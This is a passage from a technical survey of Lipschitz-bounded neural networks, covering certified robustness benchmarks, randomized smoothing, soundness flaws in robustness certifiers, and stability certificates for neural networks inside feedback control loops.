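Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by about 12 points in five years. At 108/255, AOL still has the highest certified accuracy, but it classifies far fewer unperturbed images correctly than the newer networks.

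Better layers account for only part of the progress. Lai and colleagues put seven types of layer into the LiResNet architecture and trained them all with logit annealing and generated images. Certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 ranged only from 76.4 to 78.3 percent. Cayley layers reached 77.7 percent, up from 61.4 percent in their original network. The architecture, the loss and the extra images therefore made much more difference than the choice of layer.

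ImageNet is harder, with a thousand classes and more varied photographs. At radius 36/255, the results are:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images in training | No perturbation | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 98 million | None | 47.3 | 35.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | None | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | None | 55.9 | 40.3 |
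| LipNeXt | 2 billion | None | 57.0 | 41.2 |

The largest LipNeXt network has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet. It leads by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images, but by only 0.5 points when BRONet does.

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radius 1, about seven times the earlier radius. At radius 1, LipNeXt reached a certified accuracy of 22.4 percent with two billion parameters and 21.1 percent with one billion. A LiResNet with 51 million parameters reached 14.2 percent. Training for the larger radius also lowered the largest LipNeXt's accuracy on unperturbed images from 57.0 to 41.0 percent.

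LipNeXt is the most recent image-classifier design in the October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues. LiST is newer, but it has lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and is designed mainly for accurate confidence.

### Wider networks and generated images

Hu and colleagues tested how certified accuracy depends on network size by training LipNeXt on 400 of the ImageNet classes and certifying it at radius 1. With 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. This multiplied the number of parameters by about 16, so each doubling of the parameter count added a little under two points, and the gains did not shrink over this range. Extra depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4 to 26.9 percent, and 128 layers gave 26.8 percent.

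On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, larger networks eventually overfit. Their accuracy on unperturbed images kept rising, but their certified accuracy fell. Training images generated by a diffusion model solved this problem. With these images, a LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters reached 92.7 percent accuracy and 81.7 percent certified accuracy at 36/255, the highest values in either comparison.

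The returns from extra data diminish. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. Generated images appear to add less. Adding 4 million generated images enlarged BRONet's training set more than 80-fold, or by over six doublings, and raised its certified accuracy at 36/255 by 7.7 points.

### Randomized smoothing and adversarial training

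*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the two strongest approaches to certified robustness against Euclidean perturbations. Adversarial training offers no certificate but usually resists attacks better. The methods differ as follows:

| Method | Guarantee for a prediction | Network evaluations per prediction |
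|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Proof for every perturbation within the radius | 1 |
| Randomized smoothing | The same, with a small chance of error | Thousands to tens of thousands |
| Adversarial training | None | 1 |

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the two most common answers. The certified radius, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived in 2019, is

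(σ/2) (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Ψ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

Brau and colleagues explain that this is also a Lipschitz certificate. Averaging over noise turns the classifier's abrupt jumps into gradual changes in probability, and the transformed probability Ψ⁻¹(p) has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ for any original classifier. Suppose a classifier chooses class A whenever x is positive. With noise, the probability of A is p_A = Ψ(x/σ), so Ψ⁻¹(p_A) = x/σ, which has slope 1/σ. The certified radius is then x, the distance to the boundary. In higher dimensions, the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, so no other classifier's transformed probability can change faster.

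Here, 1/σ is a Lipschitz bound on each transformed score separately, so the difference between two scores can change at a rate of up to 2/σ. The same bound on the whole vector of scores would give √2/σ.

In practice, we have to estimate p_A and p_B from samples. If all of 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, we can be 99.9 percent confident that p_A is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies raise this limit only to 3.8σ. More noise enlarges the radius, but it makes the images harder to classify.

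According to Hu and colleagues, the computation required has limited most tests of smoothing to at most 1,000 images. Existing methods usually keep the chance of a false certificate below 0.1 percent, which Hu and colleagues consider too high for security-critical uses. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by calculating how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network. Smoothing is commonly tested at radius 1 on ImageNet, but Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt at that radius only with another Lipschitz network, so their results do not show whether LipNeXt matches smoothing in accuracy.

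Adversarial training searches for a harmful perturbation of each training image and trains the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. The search may miss the worst perturbation, so a low training loss does not guarantee that the network will withstand perturbations the search did not find. Later attacks may also succeed where earlier ones failed, as they did against many defences published in 2018.

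The best result Brau and colleagues report for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is 74 percent accuracy under attack, after training on 300 million generated images. It is not directly comparable with the certified accuracies above, because the attacks here limit the largest change to any pixel value instead of the Euclidean length of the whole change. The study behind this result predicts that accuracy will level off at about 90 percent, and that closing the gap would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the existing network.

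The ResNet-18 experiments by Chiron and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, since they use the same attack and the same Euclidean radius of 0.5. Adversarial training reached 61.9 percent accuracy under attack and 87.0 percent without one. The Lipschitz network that best resisted the attack, LiST with an offset of 3, reached 53.0 and 76.9 percent. On this task, the network with a certificate was therefore about 9 points less accurate under attack and 10 points less accurate on unperturbed images.

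## What a Lipschitz certificate assumes and what it leaves out

A certified radius is a mathematical result about a network's scores. To conclude from it that a deployed classifier is safe from small disturbances, we need four premises:

1. The Lipschitz bound is at least as large as the true constant, and the running program computes the function that the proof describes.
2. Every disturbance that matters is shorter than the certified radius in the chosen norm.
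3. The prediction was correct before the disturbance.
4. A network can have useful certified radii and still be accurate.

### Certifiers that underestimate the constant

A value of L that is too low makes the certified radius too large. Power iteration can give such a value because it approaches a layer's norm from below. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), one step gave 6.6717 instead of 6.7082. If each of twenty layers had this relative error, the radius would be more than 11 percent too large. The result also depends on the starting vector. Starting from (1, −1)/√2, the method returns 2.24 however long it runs, because the vector never changes direction.

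Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the published program for GloRo networks and found three faults that an attacker could exploit:

- **Small weights.** To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it. If a layer's weights are small, this leaves the vector too short and the norm estimate too low.
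- **Ties.** If all scores are equal, the margin is zero, but the program certified such outputs at every radius. An attacker who knows the weights can find an input with this output by gradient descent.
- **Rounding to zero.** With extremely small weights, the computed Lipschitz bound became zero, so the program certified everything.

To demonstrate the first fault, Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST network with 98.45 percent accuracy and no robust training. They repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. These changes cancel out, so the network computed the same function, but the program's bound became far too small. The program reported that 98.42 percent of the test images were correctly classified and certified at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial perturbations within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.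 Someone could publish such a network as robust, and a user who checked it with the program would be misled.

The errors were small for networks that nobody had manipulated. On an MNIST network trained with the GloRo method, the original program certified 95.76 percent of test images at radius 0.3, and a sound certifier certified 95.74 percent. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 46.42 and 46.12 percent. This suggests that power iteration has little effect on results for unmanipulated networks, but it is not safe for checking a network from an untrusted source.

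### Bounding the norm from above

Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a valid bound at every step. It replaces a matrix M with MᵀM and repeats this on the result, for n steps in total. Each step squares the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the 2ⁿ-th root of the final matrix's Frobenius norm is an upper bound on ‖M‖. For the matrix above, the bound is 7.0711 before the first step, 6.7288 after one step and 6.7083 after two. It tightens quickly because each step squares the ratio between the two singular values, from 3 to 9 to 81, so the larger one soon accounts for nearly all of the Frobenius norm.

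Tobler and colleagues built a certifier on this method in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check code against a mathematical specification. They proved that whenever the program certifies an output at radius ε, no input within ε of the original has a different predicted class. The proof covers dense ReLU networks without biases. The program calculates with exact fractions, so computing the norms for a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours. Certifying each output afterwards took about 8 milliseconds.

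*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reduced the 19 hours to 19.5 seconds by running Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proved bound on the rounding error.

### Rounding inside the network

Even a verified certifier can issue a false certificate if it assumes the network computes exactly. Real networks round after each operation. Suppose a program rounds its output to the nearest 0.01. A value just below 0.015 then becomes 0.01 and a value just above it becomes 0.02, however close the two are. The rounded function therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, so increasing L cannot account for rounding.

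Murray searched for false certificates from the verified certifier and found some for three ordinary networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the usual radii, a search among images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values found none.

The result changed when Murray added a million to the input of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. Biases do not enter the Lipschitz bound, so the bound stayed the same. But 32-bit numbers just below a million are 0.0625 apart, so the network lost much of the detail in its signal. It still classified 98.33 percent of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within that distance that the network classified differently. A CIFAR-10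 network with the same kind of change had 370 false certificates, or 7.9 percent of the total.

Murray's remedy is to demand a larger margin. If L now bounds how fast the difference between two scores can change, the new condition is

margin > Lε + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the image itself and E₂ bounds it at every point within ε. The errors can be estimated more tightly by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the two runs differ. The table gives the percentage of test images that are certified and correctly classified:

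| Network | Rounding ignored | Worst-case rounding bound | Bound with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because the rounding bound grows with the norm of the input vector, and the norm of a CIFAR-10 image is about 200 times the radius. For handwritten characters this ratio is 35, and a network with the same hidden layers lost only about one percentage point.

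Murray's method certifies nothing with 16-bit numbers. This matters for the largest Lipschitz networks, because Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which a single operation can have a relative error of 1/256. Murray's program rejects a layer if this error times the number of inputs is 1 or more. In bfloat16, that rules out any layer with 256 or more inputs, and LipNeXt's layers have at least 1,024 channels. Processors often add 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which reduces the error, but Murray leaves that case to future work. Brau and colleagues also warn that whether LipNeXt's constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. LipNeXt's certificates have so far been proved only for an ideal network with exactly orthogonal weights, not for the network as it runs.

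### Disturbances outside the radius

The standard test radius for CIFAR-10, 36/255, limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. If all 3,072 pixel values change by the same amount, each can change by at most

(36/255)/√3,072 ≈ 0.65/255.

Image files store pixel values on an 8-bit scale. A certificate at this radius covers one-step changes on that scale to at most 1,296 of the 3,072 values, or a 36-step change to a single value. It does not cover making every value one step brighter. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius allows a uniform change of only 0.09 steps.

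Several common threats lie well outside this radius:

| Change to a 32-by-32 colour image | Euclidean length | Multiple of 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by one step | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| Every value changes by 8 steps, a common attack limit | 1.74 | 12 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1.73 | 12 |
| A vertical black–white edge shifts by one pixel | 9.80 | 69 |

Small rotations change edges much as shifts do. A sticker covering a few pixels can also easily change the image by more than the certified radius, although a person would still recognize the object. The certificate does not apply to such images, but the network may still classify them correctly.

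One reply is to choose a different norm. Brau and colleagues note that the argument behind the certificate works for any distance, such as the edit distance for text. To limit the largest change to any pixel value, we can replace each layer's spectral norm with the largest sum of absolute weights in any row.

For shifts and rotations, we could treat the transformation as an extra system in front of the network and multiply the gains, but the extra system's gain is large. In the edge example, a shift of one pixel moves the image by 9.80, so a 1-Lipschitz network would need a margin of √2 × 9.80, or 13.9, compared with 0.2 for a certificate at radius 36/255. A useful certificate for shifts would have to use the fact that shifted images form a small subset of all images at that distance.

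### Stable predictions that are wrong

A network that labels every image "cat" has an infinite certified radius at every image, including those it mislabels. In trained networks, too, it is common for wrong predictions to be certified as robust. On CIFAR-10, the verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues certified 46.12 percent of test images at radius 0.141, but only 35.95 percent were both certified and correctly classified, so more than a fifth of the certified predictions were wrong.

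Results from Murray allow the same calculation for other networks, before any allowance for rounding. All numbers are percentages:

| Network | Inputs certified | Accuracy on all inputs | Accuracy on certified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1 | 57.7 | 77.9 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9 | 71.9 | 75.6 |

Certified predictions are correct more often than average, probably because easy inputs tend to have large margins. The difference is large on CIFAR-10 but small on HIGGS, so a certificate cannot replace a measure of how likely a prediction is to be right.

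Brau and colleagues say that no current approach comes close to certifying correctness, which would require knowing the true label. A deployed classifier receives unlabeled images and may certify a confident answer about an object that belongs to none of its classes.

Stability can be the wrong goal. If a small change turns a handwritten 7 into a genuine 1, the prediction should change. A certificate that covers both images guarantees that the network gives them the same label, so at least one is misclassified.

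### Whether robustness has to reduce accuracy

A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself reduce accuracy, since rescaling the scores changes the constant but no prediction. *Pay Attention to Your Loss* (Béthune et al., 2022) proves that a 1-Lipschitz function can reproduce the decisions of any two-class classifier for which each class is a closed set of inputs. Béthune and colleagues conclude that 1-Lipschitz networks are not inherently less accurate, and that the loss settings control the balance between accuracy and robustness. The results for different values of L in the previous section are consistent with this.

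A large certified radius is harder to achieve, because the scores must also have a large margin relative to the Lipschitz constant. The data, the architecture and the method of proof all limit how large the radius can be.

**The data.** *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that if two training points from different classes lie close together, a classifier that gets both right must change steeply between them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured how close such points are in practice. On CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value. Attacks in robustness tests usually change each value by at most 0.031, so the images would remain far apart even if both were moved towards each other. They also found enough separation in three other image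 collections, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images.

The distances are also large in the Euclidean norm. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) reports that 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. In principle, a classifier could certify these images at half that distance, a radius of 2.29, which is about 16 times the radius 36/255.

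Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from the training methods and is not inherent in these data. The robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods.

Their proof, however, uses the distance from an input to every possible member of each class, which a learner does not know. A robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from the available examples. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), Prach and Lampert prove that for any number of training examples there are problems with three properties:

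- Some classifier has 100 percent robust accuracy.
- A simple learning algorithm always finds a classifier with 100 percent ordinary accuracy.
- Every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51 percent.

We can construct such a problem from a large set of widely separated points with random labels. Give each point one extra coordinate, equal to 0.01 for class A and −0.01 for class B. The sign of this coordinate reveals the class, so high ordinary accuracy is easy to achieve. But a perturbation of size 0.01 can set the coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to memorize each point's label. A learner trained on 1 percent of the points can only guess the labels of the rest, so its robust accuracy averages at most 50.5 percent.

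Real images are not random in this way, but robust learning can also need more data in simpler settings. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers two classes with a gap between them. Any line through the gap classifies every point correctly, but if the required radius is half the width of the gap, only the line exactly in the middle is robust. A learner needs examples near the edges of the gap to find that line, and how many it needs depends on the dimension of the data.

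**The architecture.** A network may also have too few parameters to fit the data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training points in d dimensions with partly random labels. They prove that if a network with p parameters fits these labels more closely than the noise level allows without memorizing, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

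√(nd/p),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the weights are bounded and that the inputs, scaled to a length of about 1, are spread out roughly as they would be on a high-dimensional sphere.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. The formula gives 12.4 for one million parameters, 1.5 for 64 million and 1 for 154 million. By comparison, about 50,000 parameters can be enough to fit the labels if steepness is not limited. These numbers are a rough guide, because images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values. The theorem gives a necessary size and does not show that a larger network will be robust, but it is consistent with the steady gains from wider LipNeXt networks.

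A network can have a small Lipschitz constant even when the chosen bound on it is large. Huster and colleagues show how severe this can be for the norm-product bound on ReLU networks, when the size of a change is measured by its largest coordinate. For a function of one variable, they add the sizes of all the changes in slope to the sizes of the slopes at the far left and far right. They prove that any ReLU network that computes the function has a norm-product bound of at least half this total.

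For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end. These add up to 4, so the bound must be at least 2, although the true constant is 1. For a zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine turns, the total is 20, so the bound must be at least 10, although the true constant is still 1. The sine function turns infinitely often, so no network with a finite bound can approximate it closely everywhere.

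Huster and colleagues say that the result carries over to the Euclidean norm, but the inequality they use is false. It would require the spectral norm of a matrix never to exceed its largest row sum of absolute values, and for the column (1, 1) these are √2 and 1. A similar limit does hold for networks with one hidden layer. If neuron i has input weight wᵢ and output weight aᵢ, it changes the slope by |aᵢwᵢ| where it switches on or off. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

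Σ |aᵢwᵢ| ≤ ‖a‖ ‖w‖,

so the norm-product bound is at least the total change in slope. For the zigzag with nine turns, this is 18.

The limit matters in training because a penalty on the norm product also penalizes functions that change direction often. When Huster and colleagues trained MNIST networks with such a penalty, certificates improved at first and then stopped improving, on both training and test images. This suggests that the networks were too restricted to fit the data, since poor generalization would have affected mainly the test images.

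Huster and colleagues found that bounding both layers together gives the correct value of 1 for |x|, and LipSDP also gives this value. GroupSort and residual layers, which came later, remove the obstacle by changing the architecture.

Attacks on a given network limit how many more inputs a better proof could certify. On the CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.141, Murray certified 46.1 percent of test images in exact arithmetic and found adversarial perturbations for at least 33.4 percent. A tighter bound could therefore certify at most another 20.5 percent.

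## Neural networks inside feedback loops

A feedforward network on its own has no feedback loop, so it cannot become unstable, however large its Lipschitz bound is. But when the network controls a machine, its output feeds back to its input through the machine, and the small-gain theorem applies directly.

Suppose we feed the output y of the lag 2/(s+1) back to its input through a network that computes 0.3|y|. This is the two-neuron network for the absolute value, with its output weights multiplied by 0.3. Its norm-product bound is 0.6, so the loop gain could be as high as 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the theorem can't establish stability. LipSDP gives the true Lipschitz constant, 0.3. The loop gain is then at most 0.6, so the loop is stable, and its incremental gain from a disturbance d to y is at most 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. No smaller bound is possible, because the equation for positive y is dy/dt = −0.4y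 + 2d, which has a steady-state gain of 2/0.4 = 5.

### One number or every neuron

Even the exact Lipschitz constant is sometimes not enough to prove stability. For example, a single neuron that computes −5 ReLU(y) has a Lipschitz constant of 5, so the loop gain is 10, which is too large for the small-gain theorem. But the neuron's output is negative when y is positive and zero otherwise, and the section on integral quadratic constraints showed that the lag is stable under any feedback that never has the same sign as y. If the slope of the feedback also never changes sign, the incremental gain is at most 2.

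Two kinds of test can show that a feedback loop containing a neural network is stable. The first reduces the network to its Lipschitz bound and applies the small-gain theorem. The second combines the slope inequality of every neuron with the equations of the plant in one linear matrix inequality (LMI), as Yin, Seiler and Arcak did in a 2022 paper on neural-network controllers. The unknowns in this LMI are a matrix P, which defines a stored energy xᵀPx, and a nonnegative weight for each neuron. If a solver finds values that satisfy the LMI, the energy always falls and the loop is stable.

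The full LMI uses the sign of each neuron's effect on the plant, which the Lipschitz bound discards. But the LMI has a row for every neuron, so a network with 100 layers of 50 neurons adds 5,000 rows.

### A test whose size does not grow with depth

Wang and colleagues look for a test between these two. They consider a linear discrete-time plant, a feedforward network, and a component that represents uncertainty, such as an inaccurate actuator, and satisfies known IQCs. They aim to bound the incremental gain from a disturbance to an error signal.

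They first split the full LMI in two. Let ξ be the list of all signals that can affect the network's input, and let w be the network's output. The two parts share one quadratic expression,

δξᵀY₁δξ + 2δξᵀY₃δw + δwᵀY₂δw,

with matrices Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ that the solver can choose. One LMI contains only the network and proves that this expression is never positive. The other contains only the plant and the uncertain component, and proves the gain bound for any network with that property. Wang and colleagues show that the two LMIs together are equivalent to the full one, so the split itself loses nothing.

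The small-gain test is a special case. With Y₁ = −I, Y₂ = I/L² and Y₃ = 0, the expression is nonpositive exactly when ‖δw‖ ≤ L‖δξ‖. For the neuron w = −5 ReLU(y), a more useful fact is

δw² + 5 δy δw ≤ 0.

The cross term, which belongs to Y₃, encodes the fact that the output never rises when the input rises. The small-gain test sets this term to zero.

The network's LMI is still large after the split. To shrink it, Wang and colleagues use a fast Lipschitz method such as ECLipsE to choose the neurons' weights in every layer except the last. This condenses everything before the last layer into a few matrices of fixed size. The remaining LMI has rows only for the last two layers and the plant's signals. With their simplest plant and 50 neurons per layer, it has 104 rows whether the network has 20 layers or 5,000. This first step still takes longer for deeper networks.

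Weights chosen this way may not suit the plant, so the program revises them in rounds. In each round, it solves for Y₂, Y₃ and the last layer's weights, holds these fixed while it improves Y₁, and then chooses the earlier layers' weights again for the new Y₁. Any solution it finds within ten rounds gives a valid certificate, but failure to find one is inconclusive because the full LMI might still have a solution.

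The table gives bounds on incremental gain for a plant with five state variables, computed on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Smaller values are better. ECLipsE-GC is a fast variant of ECLipsE that needs no SDP for the individual layers.

| Test | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LMI | 7.76 | 7.68 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Reduced LMI with LipDiff | 7.91 | 7.75 | 7.98 | Out of memory |
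| Reduced LMI with ECLipsE-GC | 8.85 | 8.54 | 8.75 | 7.72 |
| Small gain with LipDiff | 9.82 | 9.20 | 9.72 | Out of memory |
| Small gain with ECLipsE-GC | 10.74 | 10.73 | 11.40 | 10.29 |

When the full LMI fits in memory, the reduced LMI with weights from LipDiff gives a bound within 3 percent of the full LMI's. The small-gain bound with the same weights is 20 to 32 percent higher than the full LMI's. LipDiff did well here, although Xu and Sivaranjani had found its bounds looser than the norm product on their random networks. Chordal sparsity gave the same bounds as the full LMI but ran out of memory at the same depth.

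Wang and colleagues also tested a more realistic example, in which a 12-kilogram spacecraft docks with another. A standard linear controller and a network with two layers of 256 neurons together command the thrusters, whose strength may be off by 5 percent. The full LMI gives a bound of 1.15 on the incremental gain from a thrust disturbance to the spacecraft's position and velocity. The best reduced bound is 1.23, and the best small-gain bound is 1.79. The full LMI is practical at this size, so the reduced one is useful mainly for much deeper networks.

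### Why biases call for the incremental version

Yin, Seiler and Arcak assume that the loop's equilibrium is at zero, but biases usually move it. If the network in the loop with the lag computes 0.3|y − 1| instead of 0.3|y|, y settles at 0.375 when there is no disturbance. The network's plain gain becomes infinite, but its incremental gain is still 0.3, so the loop's incremental gain remains at most 5.

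We could find the new equilibrium and measure everything from there, but if the plant is uncertain, the equilibrium depends on the unknown part. It may not even exist, as Wang and colleagues show with the system

xₖ₊₁ = (0.5 + βₖ)xₖ + b,

where b is a constant from the network's bias and the uncertain gain βₖ alternates between 0.2 and 0.1. The LMI has a solution, so any two responses approach each other. But for b = 1 they approach an endless alternation between about 2.76 and 2.93. An incremental certificate guarantees that the loop forgets where it started. Convergence to a fixed point follows only if at least one response converges.

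### Nonlinear plants

These LMIs require a plant that is linear apart from components with known IQCs. For more general plants, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train two networks together, a controller and an energy-like function V. They try to prove that, for every disturbance up to a stated size, V falls everywhere in a region except in a small ball around the target. If the proof succeeds, a state that starts in a suitable part of the region ends up near the target and stays there.

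Their program divides the region into cells and checks each one. A Lipschitz bound on the networks helps extend the result at a cell's centre to the rest of the cell. If the rate of change of V is −0.5 at the centre and can vary by at most 10 per unit of distance, it is negative everywhere within 0.05 of the centre. A smaller constant would allow larger cells and so fewer checks. Wei and colleagues also derive bounds on the second and third derivatives of Lipschitz networks, which tighten the estimate within each cell. A Lipschitz bound on V restricts it little, since multiplying V by a small positive number changes its steepness but not whether it falls. They tested the method in simulations of six systems, including a cart with a pole balanced on it and a robot arm.

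### Recurrent networks are loops themselves

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory h, which it updates by

hₜ = φ(W_h hₜ₋₁ + W_x xₜ + b).

A recurrent network feeds its memory back into itself at the next step, so it contains a feedback loop even when it controls nothing. With a single neuron, hₜ = ReLU(a hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), the loop gain is |a|. For a = 0.9, the small-gain theorem bounds the incremental gain by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, however long the sequence is. For a = 1.1 and positive inputs, the effect of a change in the first input is 117 times larger after fifty steps and continues to grow, so no single Lipschitz bound holds for sequences of every length.

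Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute a Lipschitz bound for a recurrent network run for a fixed number of steps. They write the steps out as the layers of a feedforward network with repeated weights, then adapt LipSDP to it. They also count the starting memory as an input, because some controllers restart their network so often that errors in the starting memory never die out. They tested the bound on a network that predicts the levels in a system of tanks. For short sequences, the bound was about 1 percent above the steepest response found by a search. For longer sequences, it was about 30 percent above.

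Recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs), which Revay, Wang and Manchester introduced, are stable by construction. A REN is a feedback loop between a linear system, whose matrices training can adjust, and a layer of ordinary activations. It has the same structure as the loops that Lur'e and Postnikov studied. The output w of the activations can also feed directly into their own input within a single time step:

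wₜ = σ(D wₜ + other terms).

This equation has w on both sides, so it must be solved for w, and it may have no solution. With one neuron, w = ReLU(0.5w + 1) has the solution w = 2, but w = ReLU(2w + 1) has none. The rules that generate a REN's weights exclude such cases.

The REN is also contracting, meaning that any two responses to the same input approach each other exponentially fast, and it can be built to satisfy a chosen Lipschitz bound. Training adjusts unconstrained parameters, and every choice of their values produces a network with the required properties, so the optimizer needs no LMI solver.

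The drawback of a REN is the time needed to solve its equation at every step. In the robust recurrent deep network (R2DN), Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, remove the matrix D and put a complete 1-Lipschitz network φ in place of the activation layer:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B₁wₜ + …, vₜ = C₁xₜ + …, wₜ = φ(vₜ).

The loop is contracting if the linear system's gain from w to v is below one, by the incremental small-gain theorem. What remains is to generate matrices with such a gain from unconstrained numbers. With one state variable, choose any numbers b and c and any invertible 2-by-2 matrix X, and add c² and b² to the diagonal entries of XᵀX. Let E be the average of the two new diagonal entries, and let g be the off-diagonal entry. Then set

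A = g/E, B₁ = b/E, C₁ = c.

The gain from w to v is |bc|/(E − |g|), which is always below one. Since XᵀX has only positive eigenvalues, |g| is less than the average of the matrix's diagonal entries, which is E − (b² + c²)/2. So E − |g| is greater than (b² + c²)/2, which is at least |bc|. For example, if b = c = 1 and X has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then A = B₁ = 0.4 and the gain is 0.67.

Requiring a loop gain below one is restrictive for a given pair of components, but Barbara and colleagues point out that it is less restrictive when both are trained. If rescaling v and w would make a loop satisfy the condition, training can include that rescaling in the linear system and the network.

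In tests, R2DNs ran 14 to 46 times faster than RENs on a graphics processor. They were slightly less accurate than RENs at predicting the vibrations of an F-16 aircraft and classifying CIFAR-10 images, but better at estimating the state of a chemical reaction model. All the models tested were contracting, but none had a prescribed Lipschitz bound, so the tests did not measure how well an R2DN performs when the bound is tight.

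### Controllers that react to surprises

A stable network can still destabilize the plant it controls, just as positive feedback with a gain above 0.5 destabilizes the lag. The design must therefore account for the plant to guarantee a stable loop.

One way to do this goes back to a method that Dante Youla and colleagues published in 1976. The controller runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and gives the learned network only the difference between the measured and the predicted output. For the lag with a command u and a disturbance d, the plant and the model are

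dy/dt = −y + 2(u + d) and dŷ/dt = −ŷ + 2u.

The difference e = y − ŷ then follows de/dt = −e + 2d. The command does not appear in this equation, so the network's output cannot return to its input. Because there is no loop, a network with a gain of 100 is as safe for stability as one with a gain of 0.1.

If the model is wrong, a weak loop reappears. Suppose that the real plant has 2.2 where the model has 2. Then

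de/dt = −e + 0.2u + 2.2d,

so the gain from u to e is 0.2, and the small-gain theorem allows the network a Lipschitz constant of up to 5. A network that received y directly would face a gain of 2.2 and could have a constant of only about 0.45. An accurate model therefore lets the network respond much more strongly.

In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine this structure with a REN and call the result a Youla-REN. They add the REN's output to the commands of a conventional controller that already stabilizes the plant. For linear plants, they prove that the structure can represent all and only the controllers that make the loop contracting and Lipschitz.

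The guarantee is weaker for nonlinear plants whose full state the controller cannot measure. Disturbances can make the prediction error depend on the commands, as in Barbara and colleagues' example xₜ₊₁ = 0.5|xₜ| + uₜ + wₜ. With a steep network and a constant disturbance w, two responses from different starting points never converge. Barbara and colleagues prove that the distance between them still stays within a limit proportional to the size of the disturbance.

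One test of the Youla-REN used Doyle's 1978 counterexample, for which the optimal LQG controller can have almost no stability margin. Training used simulated runs of 100 seconds, and the comparison was a REN that received the measurements directly. That REN never came near the optimal cost, and some of its controllers looked good for 100 seconds but became unstable in longer runs. The Youla-REN approached the optimal cost and remained stable throughout.

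This guarantee assumes an exact model. A controller that comes close to the optimal one may have an equally small margin.

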